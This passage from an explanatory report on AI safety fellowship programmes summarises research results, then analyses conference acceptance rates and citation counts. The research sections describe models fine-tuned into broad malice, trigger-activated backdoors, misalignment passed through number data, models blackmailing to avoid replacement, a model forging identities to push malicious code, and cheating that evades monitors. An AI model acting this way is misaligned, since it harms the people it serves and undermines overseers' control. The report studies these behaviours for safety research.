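Both kinds of judge did best with debate. The team also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one a separate model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

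To explain the difference, the researchers rated debaters on the Elo scale used in chess. If *C* is the rating of the debater with the correct answer and *W* is the rating of its opponent, the judge picks the correct answer with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*W* − *C*)/400)). The probability is 50% when the ratings are equal and 76% when the debater with the correct answer leads by 200 points. The same model had a higher rating when it argued for the truth, and this advantage grew as the model became more persuasive. A consultant has no opponent, so extra skill can make a false answer just as convincing as a true one.

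The main limitation is that the debating models had more information than the judges but were not necessarily better at reasoning. Developers had also already trained these models to be fairly honest, so the result may not hold for a model that is trying to deceive. Without verified quotations, a debater could make up a story that the judge cannot check. Khan and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with the same kind of question found no benefit from debates between language models.

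*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. When people were unsure of an answer, models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. False arguments were less successful only when people were already confident of the truth. These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, so the findings don't contradict Khan's main result, but they suggest that the truth has little advantage when nobody argues for the other side.

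MATS paid two of the authors, John Hughes and Dan Valentine, for part of the project. Hughes ran the experiments with language models and Valentine those with people. Akbir Khan of University College London led the work, and Perez was again the last author.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and seven co-authors, including the MATS fellow Daniel Tan, reported that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior could make it misbehave much more widely. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's team discovered the effect by accident.

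As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so about 80% of the time. But it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It told someone fed up with her husband that having him killed "could be a fresh start", according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* reports that the original GPT-4o gave no such answers, while the fine-tuned version gave them 20% of the time and a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 did so 50% of the time. Josep Curto, an outside expert whom Pulzo quotes, said that small models barely changed.

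The control experiments are the strongest part of the study because they rule out several simple explanations. MATS and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describe most of these experiments, and MeteoWeb's *La scienza dimostra come l’intelligenza artificiale può diventare malvagia* (2026) describes the test with numbers.

| Training data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | Often malicious |
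| Secure code | Normal |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a computer security class | Normal |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Malicious only when the trigger appears |
| Number sequences from a model told to be evil | Often malicious |

In the third condition, the answers were still insecure, but the request gave the assistant an innocent reason to write them. The model therefore seems to learn something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code. The trigger condition is a practical problem for developers, who might test a model thoroughly without ever using the trigger.

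The 20% rate depends heavily on which questions were asked, since the main test had only eight. The fine-tuned models also sometimes behaved normally. *Nature* published the study in January 2026. According to Nature Asia (2026), it was still unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

### Why narrow training spreads

OpenAI researchers soon reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 examples for each. Advice that was subtly wrong caused slightly more misalignment than advice that was obviously wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also produced the effect, even though a reward carries far less information than a written example. But when models learned to cheat on real coding tasks,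 they became more deceptive without becoming broadly malicious.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used sparse autoencoders, the tools that an earlier MATS fellow had helped to develop:

1. They ran the model on the same questions before and after fine-tuning and recorded how active each of 2.1 million features was.
2. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
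3. They added each feature to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models to see whether it reduced misbehaviour.
4. They read the texts that activated the most effective features.

The most influential feature seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Wang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened characters the model had already learned from its original training text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature made a normal model misbehave up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found stories about villains and domination.

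Li and colleagues proposed that misbehaviour spreads to prompts the original model already represents in a similar way to the training data, and rejected the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. For each test prompt, they measured the distance 1 − cos(*p*, *c*), where *p* is the model's activations for the prompt and *c* is the average for the training data. The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, distance and "evilness" after fine-tuning had an average correlation of −0.73, so closer prompts tended to receive worse answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

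This result is useful because it lets researchers predict where problems will appear before they train the model. But the correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because the team averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts. An AI judge gave the scores, and it agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.60). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict behaviour afterwards.

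Misalignment also depends on the format of the training data. It fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues changed only the format, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code. The internal change caused by bad medical advice was similar to the one caused by bad financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but unrelated to the one caused by insecure code (−0.04). This is hard to reconcile with a single "evil" direction shared by all misaligned models. It doesn't refute the persona-feature experiments, in which adding those features did change behaviour. Both explanations may be partly right, with distance determining which prompts are affected and persona features influencing how the model answers them.

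Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls it robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it was very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples at first appeared to fix a misaligned model almost immediately there, but this was mostly due to differences in answer length. That casts some doubt on OpenAI's report that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) says the effect in Qwen2.5, an open model, depends on the training method.

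Emergent misalignment has become a standard laboratory example despite these disputes, and even though nobody fully understands it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes it as one of four kinds of deliberately flawed model for testing a training method.

### Subliminal learning

One of the best-known projects from the Anthropic Fellows Program found that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up of the original 2025 study by Alex Cloud and colleagues. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes says it is cats.

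According to Anthropic, a student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model can also pick up the teacher's misalignment, even when the data is strictly filtered. This happens only if the two share the same base model, which suggests that the trait passes through something specific to how they are built rather than through a hidden message that any model could read.

A made-up model with two adjustable weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this could happen. Suppose its tendency to write certain numbers is *a* + *b*, its liking for owls is *b*, and both weights start at zero. Raising *b* to 1 in the teacher makes it like owls and also raises its number tendency to 1. Training the student only to match that number tendency raises both of its weights to 0.5, because they affect the tendency equally, so its liking for owls also rises to 0.5. In a differently built student, where liking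 for owls is *a* − *b*, the same training would leave the liking at zero. The example assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, so it doesn't directly explain why the effect occurs when the teacher has only received an instruction.

Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and reproduced it in a small Qwen model. Another group found it in Google's Gemma 3. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. It concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If this explanation is right, developers who fine-tune all of a model's weights may have less to worry about, but outsiders can't test it on the models that produced the strongest results.

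The experiment is artificial, because few people train an assistant on lists of numbers, but developers do train new models on text written by older ones. The shared-base condition means the risk would be greatest when a company trains on its own models' output, and smaller when it trains on a competitor's. Hughes (2026) covered the study for the popular science site Live Science in June 2026, in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, and reported that scientists still could not explain the result.

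### Agentic misalignment

Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning both require unusual training. Anthropic's fellows also tested 16 leading models as released, placing them in simulated companies where they could read sensitive information and send emails without human approval. When they faced replacement or their goals conflicted with the company's, models from several developers took harmful actions, including blackmail.

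Anthropic presents this work as a "model organism", a controlled example of a problem that researchers can study before it occurs naturally. A model organism doesn't have to be typical, so the experiment can be useful even though it was contrived, which is the most common objection to it. The researchers wrote the scenario, chose what the model would discover, and gave it a motive and a way to act. The frequency of blackmail in the test is therefore not an estimate of how often it would happen in a real office. A model may also recognise that the situation is artificial and respond as it would to fiction.

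The study tested 16 models, which addresses the objection that the behaviour came from one developer's mistake. The result is good evidence that current training methods don't reliably prevent such behaviour under pressure, but poor evidence of how common it is.

*HireWatch*, a project by the MATS fellow Huy Nghiem and two co-authors, tested whether models follow illegal instructions in hiring, a failure less dramatic than blackmail but easier to imagine happening today. They asked 18 models to choose job interview questions from a list of 200, some of which were illegal under US employment law. Over about 100,000 trials, the models usually obeyed the law when they knew only the type of job, but readily broke it when a manager or a company policy told them to. Legal reminders reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

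Events have also weakened the argument that models act harmfully on their own only in invented scenarios. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* (2026) describes unauthorised actions by AI models, including a case in which a model created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. The circumstances were different, so this doesn't confirm the blackmail result, but it makes such simulations harder to dismiss as fiction.

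### A 2026 method that others are already testing

Anthropic's list of fellows' work includes model spec midtraining, a 2026 method for training a model to follow a consistent character. Its supporters hope good behaviour learned this way will carry over to new situations, which would be the opposite of emergent misalignment.

MATS fellow Mohammad Omar Khursheed and two co-authors tested how well such training holds up. In *"It's Just a Small Weapon"*, they trained an open OpenAI model to follow a written set of principles, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking them. One experiment rewarded answers to harmful requests disguised as maths problems, and the other rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The model learned both behaviours easily, although character training slightly slowed the first. The model also made more excuses when it gave harmful answers, and some of its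 cheating was harder for monitoring systems to catch.

The result suggests that character training may not protect a model from later mistakes in its rewards. But the team tested only one model, with 20 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

### What the projects have in common

Most of these projects produced an effect that can be explained in a sentence, such as a model that learns a preference for owls from a list of numbers. Such results are easy to repeat and argue about, which helps explain why so many papers followed. Sycophancy is a partial exception because researchers had already seen it in simpler tests, and the 2023 study mainly showed how widespread it was.

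Most of the experiments also needed few resources. Betley's team used 6,000 examples and existing models, and Sharma's team questioned existing assistants. Nobody had to train a large model from scratch, so the work could fit into the months of a fellowship. The debate experiments took more, because Khan's team needed over a thousand hours of paid work to collect 6,476 human judgements.

Experienced researchers had usually done related work before these projects began. Perez had published on sycophancy and on debate before he worked with the fellows on either subject. Owain Evans, the last author of the emergent misalignment study, had helped create a well-known test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The AI Safety Camp team had guidance throughout its project from Evan Hubinger and from Rohin Shah, who proposed the term "goal misgeneralisation". The team also used earlier ideas,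 including the maze with a fixed goal, which Hubinger had suggested in a 2020 forum post, and the game with keys and chests, which Matthew Barnett had proposed a year before that.

These features may make success more likely in a short programme, but the successful projects alone can't show by how much. Measuring that would also require knowing how many fellows had a cheap experiment and an experienced mentor but found nothing surprising, and the programmes don't publish that number.

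## What acceptance at a conference or workshop shows

Few fellowship papers become as well known as the ones on steering or emergent misalignment, so organisers usually cite conference acceptances as evidence that their fellows do good work. The strength of this evidence depends on which part of the conference accepted the paper and how much luck the decision involved.

### How reviewers decide

At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, a senior researcher called an area chair weighs the reviews of each main-track paper. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who chaired NeurIPS 2014, describe that year's scoring form in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, where 5 meant just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 just above it. The criteria were technical soundness, clarity, originality and significance. Reviewers also rated their confidence from 1, an educated guess,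 to 5.

Authors then answer the reviews in a rebuttal. For its 2026 conference, ICLR released reviews on 11 November, allowed discussion until 3 December and announced decisions on 22 January. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a trial this year in which area chairs write a first assessment before the rebuttal to guide the authors' replies.

Acceptance depends on more than reviewers' scores. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs often sided with an area chair who argued strongly for a paper that reviewers disliked. They also rejected some highly rated papers because an area chair had found serious problems that the reviewers missed. Some reviewers raised their scores only to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion. In 11 cases the chairs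 rejected a paper because one of its authors had been grossly negligent as a reviewer, a reason unrelated to the paper's quality.

NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025. In 2026, ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions (26.6%), and ICLR accepted 27.4%. NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* describes a 2021 survey in which authors vastly overestimated their chances of acceptance and co-authors disagreed about the quality of their joint papers. About half said the first reviews had changed their opinion of their own paper, so reviews give authors useful information even when their paper is rejected.

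### What "accepted at NeurIPS" can mean

A paper can appear at NeurIPS by at least five routes, and each has its own selection process.

| Route | Who selects the paper | How selective |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | Reviewers, area chairs and programme chairs | 5,290 of 21,575 in 2025 (24.5%) |
| Position papers, which argue for a view | A separate committee | 40 of 496 in 2025 (8%) |
| Evaluations and datasets | A separate committee | – |
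| Journal track | A journal, before NeurIPS is involved | 88 papers in 2026 |
| Workshops | The organisers of each workshop | Varies by workshop |

The acceptance rates for position papers and the main track have different denominators. NeurIPS (2025) received nearly 700 position papers but calculated its 8% from the 496 left after withdrawals and early rejections, while the main-track rate covers all valid submissions. For its journal track, NeurIPS (2026) took 64 of 88 papers from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which reviews papers all year. Those papers passed a rigorous review, but not the main track's. A fellow who finishes well before the conference's deadline could use this route to present there without waiting for it.

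A conference's name on a paper misleads most often when the paper was accepted at a workshop. NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals. At least two reviewers read each proposal and considered its topic, organisers, speakers and logistics. The acceptance rates for these proposals were between 21.5% and 25.4% depending on the city, similar to the main-track rate for papers. Each workshop then issues its own call for papers and sets its own standard for accepting them. ICML had 44 workshops this year and ICLR (2026) accepted 40, so a fellow could choose from almost 200 across the three conferences.

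Workshop organisers also have far less time to review papers than main-track organisers. NeurIPS suggested that authors submit workshop papers by 29 August and wanted decisions by 29 September, a month later. In NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*, main-track papers were due on 6 May and decisions on 24 September, about 20 weeks later. A month is enough to reject work that is off topic or obviously broken, but rarely enough to ask for new experiments and check them. A workshop is still a sensible first place to submit a ten-week project, because attendees usually work on the same problem and can point out what is missing.

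Some institutions report main-track and workshop papers separately. MCML (2026), a machine learning centre in Munich, lists 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, with 94 in the main track and 16 in workshops. Treating all 110 as main-track papers would overstate the main-track count by 17%. The error can be much larger for a fellowship, since most of its papers may be in workshops.

### Two committees, the same papers

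NeurIPS has twice measured how much its main-track decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one. The conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) gives the results. The table's 2021 counts of unanimous decisions are calculated from the number of disagreements and the share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected (50.6%).

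| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| One accepted, one rejected | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Both rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Chance that one committee accepts a paper the other accepted | 51% | 49% |
| Chance that one committee accepts a paper the other rejected | 18% | 15% |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, mostly on which to reject. About half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had run its review again. Committees choosing at random would have agreed on only about 23.5% of the accepted papers in 2014. The 2014 experiment was small, and Cortes and Lawrence put the true overlap between 38% and the low 60s. The much larger 2021 experiment had almost the same result.

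To find out why, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts: a quality that all reviewers see (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general strictness (0.24) and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper (1.27). After correcting for strictness, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Some of this is reasonable disagreement about what counts as original or important. In a simulation with three reviewers per paper, this amount of disagreement alone produced lists of accepted papers that overlapped by about 62%. Adding reviewers increased the overlap, but by less with each extra reviewer.

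The 2021 analysis suggests that accepting fewer papers would make decisions more arbitrary, because more of the decisions would be between papers that reviewers find hard to separate. NeurIPS's 8% acceptance rate for position papers therefore doesn't show that they are three times better than main-track papers. Agreement between committees wouldn't prove that their decisions were right either. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that accepted papers for having many references would agree perfectly.

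### What this implies for one fellowship paper

These figures can be used in a simple model to estimate what one acceptance is worth. Suppose 21 of every 100 submissions are strong papers with a 70% chance of acceptance per attempt, and the other 79 are ordinary papers with a 10% chance. Two committees would then each accept about 23% of papers and disagree on 23%, which matches the 2021 experiment. Suppose also that authors resubmit every rejected paper, unchanged, up to twice.

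| | Submitted | Accepted at the first attempt | Accepted within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong papers | 21 | 15 | 20 |
| Ordinary papers | 79 | 8 | 21 |
| Share that are strong | 21% | 65% | 49% |

The probability that a paper is strong rather than ordinary rises from 21% to 65% if it is accepted at the first attempt, and falls to about 8% if it is rejected. After three attempts, nearly every strong paper has been accepted, but so have more than a quarter of the ordinary ones, so acceptance is then weaker evidence that a paper is strong. Lists of accepted papers normally omit how many attempts each one took.

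The exact shares mean little, because other divisions into strong and ordinary papers would fit the experiments just as well. The model also leaves out revision, though many papers improve between attempts. Most fellows have an experienced mentor as co-author, so their papers may be more likely to be strong than the average submission. If so, an acceptance would leave the reader more than 65% confident that the paper is strong.

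The same luck affects a small programme's record. The average accepted paper has about a 50% chance of being accepted again by a different committee. If that held for each of LASR Labs' three main-track papers at NeurIPS 2025, the chance of all three being accepted again would be one in eight, and the expected number would be one and a half. A programme could therefore go from three main-track papers to one the next year without having become worse. For a programme the size of MATS, with dozens of papers, much of this luck averages out.

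Scores are also a poor guide to which accepted papers later matter. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with citation counts and found no significant correlation among the 414 accepted papers (0.05). This may be partly because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, so the scores varied little. Among rejected papers the correlation was weak but real (0.22), and they concluded that reviewers are better at spotting poor papers than good ones. They traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and 427 of those had appeared elsewhere, many at conferences of similar standing. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

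Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging researchers by their number of top conference papers, especially early in their careers, when they have too few papers for luck to even out. Most fellows are at that stage. One fellow may have a paper accepted and another may have one rejected for equally good work, and a grant-maker or doctoral programme comparing them sees only the outcomes.

### Fellowship papers at top venues

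The closest figure to a top-venue publication rate for any fellowship comes from the 2025 MATS alumni survey. The survey received 123 responses, 106 of which could be matched to the fourth cohort or a later one. Respondents self-reported whether they had a paper at a top-tier conference. The headcounts below are calculated from the percentages.

| MATS cohort | Main programme only | Extension |
|---|---|---|
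| 4 | 3 of 10 (30%) | – |
| 5 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 6 | 4 of 11 (36%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| 7 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 8 | 2 of 15 (13%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |

Of the 106 respondents, 35 (33%) reported a top-tier paper, which is about half of those with any publication. The rates in the table range from 13% to 75%, but both of these figures come from very few people. The 75% is three of the four respondents from the fifth cohort's extension, and one different answer could have made it 50%. Even if those four were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 30% and 95%. The 13% is two of fifteen respondents, for which the range is about 4% to 38%. The two ranges overlap, so both groups could have the same underlying rate.

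The respondents were also volunteers rather than a random sample, and volunteers tend to be the more successful alumni. The MATS publication record lists 25 people in the fifth cohort's extension. Based on the survey alone, the share with a top-tier paper could be anywhere from 12%, if only the three who reported one had one, to 96%, if everyone who didn't answer also had one.

The eighth cohort finished its main programme in the summer of 2025, just before or during the survey, so no project begun that June could have gone through a full main-track review by then. The six alumni who reported a top-tier paper must have been counting earlier work, other work or workshop papers. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what the fellowship itself produced, at least for that cohort.

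Lists of papers are a little easier to interpret, because a reader can look up where each one appeared. LASR Labs' papers went to workshops in 2024, and some went to the main track in 2025. The programme seems to have moved to venues that are harder to get into, though this is based on only a handful of papers.

EleutherAI, an open research group, ran a free online summer programme in 2025 that was only partly about safety. It accepted 142 people onto 12 projects, and 99 were still active at the end. It lists four papers, all accepted by workshops or a similar session rather than a main track: one at a music technology conference, one at an audio conference, one at NeurIPS and one at ICLR. EleutherAI had no budget and says most of the participants involved were publishing for the first time. Four workshop papers is therefore a respectable result, and would look poor only beside a programme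 that pays its fellows to work full time.

### The argument over AI Safety Camp

In 2024, AI Safety Camp's appeal for funds led to an argument about whether top venues are the right test. A commenter found two papers since 2022 on the camp's list, one in what he called a second-tier journal and the other in a NeurIPS workshop, but none at a top conference. He counted 52 participants in the latest edition and thought this was a poor rate, since teams from the previous two editions had had time to publish.

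The organisers, who saw the camp mainly as training, replied that the list covered only what came directly out of its projects. They said that counting what alumni did later would be a better measure, and that some alumni had long publication records. They saw published papers as a sanity check and would have worried if the number fell from one edition to the next. One organiser added that a programme can easily game prestige by aiming for it, and that most groundbreaking safety research did not first appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

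The commenter accepted part of this. He had said himself that alumni's later research was the right thing to count, but he did not have time to count it. He defended conferences as a way for newcomers to meet experienced researchers, and peer review as a basic check that work is new, clearly written and above some minimum standard. He thought this applied more and more to interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, which by then had an established place at the main conferences.

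The organisers' reply is convincing about the camp's purpose but less so about whether it works. If later work is the better measure, the closest anyone has come to counting it is Arb Research's finding that 21% of participants first published after the camp. That figure doesn't measure how many would have published anyway, which the organisers admitted was hard to find out. The commenter's count also depends on how papers are dated. The goal misgeneralisation paper reached ICML in 2022, but the list may have dated it by its 2021 preprint.

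### Forum posts

In the same discussion, an organiser invited readers to judge the quality of about 50 outputs from past camps. The commenter said he didn't have the time or expertise to judge most of them. He picked a forum post on soft optimisation, a family of methods that avoid pursuing a goal to the extreme, because it cited his own work. He judged it somewhat weaker than a post of his that had taken nine person-weeks, and estimated that the camp team had spent 24 person-weeks on theirs. A team member replied that it was more like 12 to 15, and that the team were part-time beginners.

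In that exchange, an expert gave a frank opinion and a participant corrected a factual error, and anyone can still read the whole discussion. But nobody was responsible for reviewing the other posts. A conference assigns several reviewers to every submission, whereas a forum post gets careful criticism only if a qualified reader happens to be interested.

Karma is the total of readers' votes on a post. On LessWrong, votes from users with high karma count for more, so a high score means that established members found the post interesting and well reasoned. But voters rarely rerun the code, and they see the author's name, which main-track reviewers normally don't. A clear post by a well-known mentor on a fashionable topic will get votes faster than a careful negative result by a newcomer. Karma is therefore a poor way to compare the quality of fellows' projects when one subject is more popular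 than the other.

LessWrong moderators mainly keep out spam, off-topic material and writing that falls below the site's standard of reasoning. When they promote a post to the Alignment Forum, they judge it relevant and worth researchers' attention, but they do not vouch for its results. In this respect, promotion is closer to workshop acceptance than to main-track acceptance, though it involves no written reviews or deadline.

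Some forum posts have nonetheless mattered before any paper existed. The fellows' work on sparse autoencoders, activation addition and the maze in the goal misgeneralisation experiments drew on earlier posts. In each case, a later paper tested the idea and provided much of the evidence for it.

Other posts have been enough on their own, such as Google DeepMind's post about its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which explained to other researchers why a leading team had changed its priorities. So the camp organiser's remark about groundbreaking research is partly right, at least for this field's early ideas. But these examples are all posts that people remember, and a fellow's typical post receives a few comments and no follow-up. An outsider can usually judge such a post best by checking whether the code is public, whether the author compared the method with a simple alternative,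 and whether a knowledgeable commenter tried to find flaws in the argument.

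## Citations and how unevenly they fall

Citations build up for years after a paper is reviewed, as researchers find reason to mention it. A paper's citation count is the number of later works a database has found that list it in their references. Databases differ in whether they include preprints and theses. All the fellowship figures below come from MATS, which doesn't say which database it uses.

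### Mean, median and h-index

Suppose a programme has produced seven papers, with 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 and 325 citations. The mean is the total divided by the number of papers, or 350 / 7 = 50. The median is the middle value when the papers are in order, which is 5. The h-index is 4, because four papers have at least 4 citations each but fewer than five have at least 5.

| Measure | All seven papers | Without the most cited paper | If that paper had ten times as many citations |
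|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 350 | 25 | 3,275 |
| Mean | 50 | 4.2 | 468 |
| Median | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| h-index | 4 | 3 | 4 |

None of the seven papers has close to 50 citations. The mean depends almost entirely on one paper, while removing that paper hardly changes the median or the h-index. But the h-index can't fall over time or exceed the number of papers, so a large, old programme will usually have a higher one than a small, new programme with equally good papers.

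### Citations per fellow and the age of a cohort

In MATS's publication record for its alumni, mean citations per fellow range from 45.9 for the fifth cohort's extension fellows to 0.9 for eighth-cohort fellows who did only the main programme. The eighth cohort's work is newer and has had less time to be cited, so this fiftyfold gap does not by itself show a collapse in quality.

Age alone should produce a steep decline in citations from older to newer cohorts. If a cohort's papers come out at a steady pace, and each then gains citations at a steady pace, the total grows with the square of the time since the cohort began. The expected mean for a cohort that began *t* months ago is therefore *k* × *t*². The fifth cohort's mean of 43.8 citations after 28 months gives a *k* of about 0.056, and the last column of the table shows the expected means for the other cohorts at that value.

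| Cohort | Months from its start to May 2026 | Main programme only | Extension | Both groups | Expected from age alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 41.7 | 45.9 | 43.8 | 43.8 (used to set *k*) |
| 6 | 23 | 33.0 | 37.8 | 35.1 | 29.6 |
| 7 | 16 | 10.3 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 11 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 4 | 2.2 | – | 2.2 | 0.9 |

The fifth cohort has 6.5 times as many citations per fellow as the eighth, which matches the rule's prediction. The ninth cohort is above its prediction, but MATS credits it with about six months, which would raise the prediction to 2.0. Age can explain nearly all of the difference between whole cohorts. Other things may also have changed, since five points are easy to fit with a curve and a gradual fall in quality would also give older cohorts more citations.

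The age of the papers can't explain differences within a cohort. The remaining eightfold part of the fiftyfold gap is between people in the eighth cohort who continued and those who did not. But the group with a mean of 0.9 has only 21 people, with about 19 citations between them. One more paper with 40 citations would have tripled their average.

The median number of papers per fellow, which ranges from 0 to 3 across the groups, depends much less on a cohort's age than citations do. It was 1 in both groups of the fifth cohort and 2 in both groups of the seventh, although the seventh cohort had barely a third as many citations per fellow. Fellows can publish two papers within a year, but other researchers need longer to publish work that cites them.

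A mean per fellow also counts a joint paper's citations once for each fellow on it. A 2024 paper about training models to resist harmful behaviour has 128 citations, and MATS names five fellows on it. The paper would therefore add 640 citations to their cohort's total, and the fifth cohort's total is only about 2,230.

### How much goes to the top five

MATS also gives citation counts for individual papers, grouped by cohort. Its *Winter 2023* covers the winter of 2022–23, and its *Summer 2023* covers the next cohort. Most of the counts date from between March and August 2026.

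| Cohort | Papers with a count | Mean | Median | Share held by the most cited paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 8 | 319 | 266 | 30% |
| Summer 2023 | 18 | 214 | 56 | 28% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 19 | 65 | 20 | 36% |
| Winter 2025 | 46 | 19 | 8 | 15% |

The mean citation count is above the median in every cohort, usually two to four times as high. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, one paper has 449 citations and four others have two each. MATS lists its winter 2025 papers under the heading "Related research", so some may not have begun in the programme.

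These lists and 17 other papers make up a tally of 108 papers with 8,985 citations. The 17 are 14 from MATS's summer 2024 cohort, two from its summer 2022 cohort, and *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues. The five most cited papers have 3,889 citations, or 43% of the total. They are on sparse autoencoders (1,062), representation engineering (924), sycophancy (757), contrastive activation addition (671) and activation addition (475). Representation engineering is a way of reading and changing concepts such as honesty in a model's activations.

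The top five papers' share of citations to all MATS papers must be lower, because the tally covers about half of the 215 or more publications that MATS claims. If the other 107 average 19 citations each, as the winter 2025 papers do, they add about 2,000 citations and the top five hold 35%. If the total is instead the more than 17,000 citations listed on MATS's application page, the top five hold 23%.

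That last figure is probably too low. MATS claims an h-index of 59, but the tally gives 39, and only 29 of its papers have 59 citations or more. To reach 59, the papers outside the tally, many of them recent, would have to include another 30 with at least 59 citations. MATS more likely takes its headline figures from a database that finds more citations, in which case the top five papers would also have more than 3,889. Roughly a third is a reasonable estimate.

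### What else raises a citation count

Besides age, the size of a paper's audience has a large effect on its citation count. The paper with 449 citations found that language models recognise and prefer their own writing when they act as judges. Researchers in many fields use one model to grade another's answers, so the result matters to them even if they have no interest in AI safety. Two of the papers with two citations, from the same cohort, are theoretical. One proves conditions under which an AI agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will also accept it in a similar one. The other explains why a model trained to predict text or actions can go wrong when someone uses it as an agent. Few people work on either question, and the counts are weak evidence of whether the proofs are correct or important.

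Researchers also cite the benchmarks they use. WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, has 390 citations. Researchers normally cite it when they use it to test whether a model has forgotten dangerous information. Later MATS fellows used it in a paper on models that deliberately underperform and another on removing knowledge from models, so as the programme grows, some of its citations come from its own fellows. Fellows have also made benchmarks that are rarely cited, including one for methods of supervising AI systems, with one citation, and another for testing interpretability tools, with seven.

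Well-known co-authors attract readers, and long author lists include more people who may later cite their own work. WMDP has 57 authors and the representation engineering paper has 21. But a well-known co-author isn't enough to get a paper widely cited. Neel Nanda co-authored six papers in the two 2023 lists, and their citation counts range from 6 to 331.

A paper can also collect citations because other researchers think it is wrong or oversold. The sparse autoencoder paper by Cunningham and colleagues is the clearest example among fellowship papers. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues pointed to a growing number of studies reporting problems with the method. MATS fellow David Chanin co-wrote two of these studies, which argue that common ways of setting up autoencoders mix separate features together. Critics of a method normally cite the work that introduced it, so some of the paper's 1,062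 citations come from researchers explaining what autoencoders can't do. The count doesn't separate these from citations by researchers who found the method useful. The criticism doesn't make the paper a bad one, since researchers rarely spend months testing an idea that nobody has taken up.

Publishing the same work twice can lower its citation count. MATS lists the preprint on emergent misalignment with 127 citations and the later *Nature* article as a separate entry with no count. Papers that cite only the article may be missing from the total.

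### Judging a programme by its best results

Citations to MATS papers are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few papers account for a large part of the total. Ten of the 108 papers in the tally have 64% of the citations, and the least cited half have about 3%.

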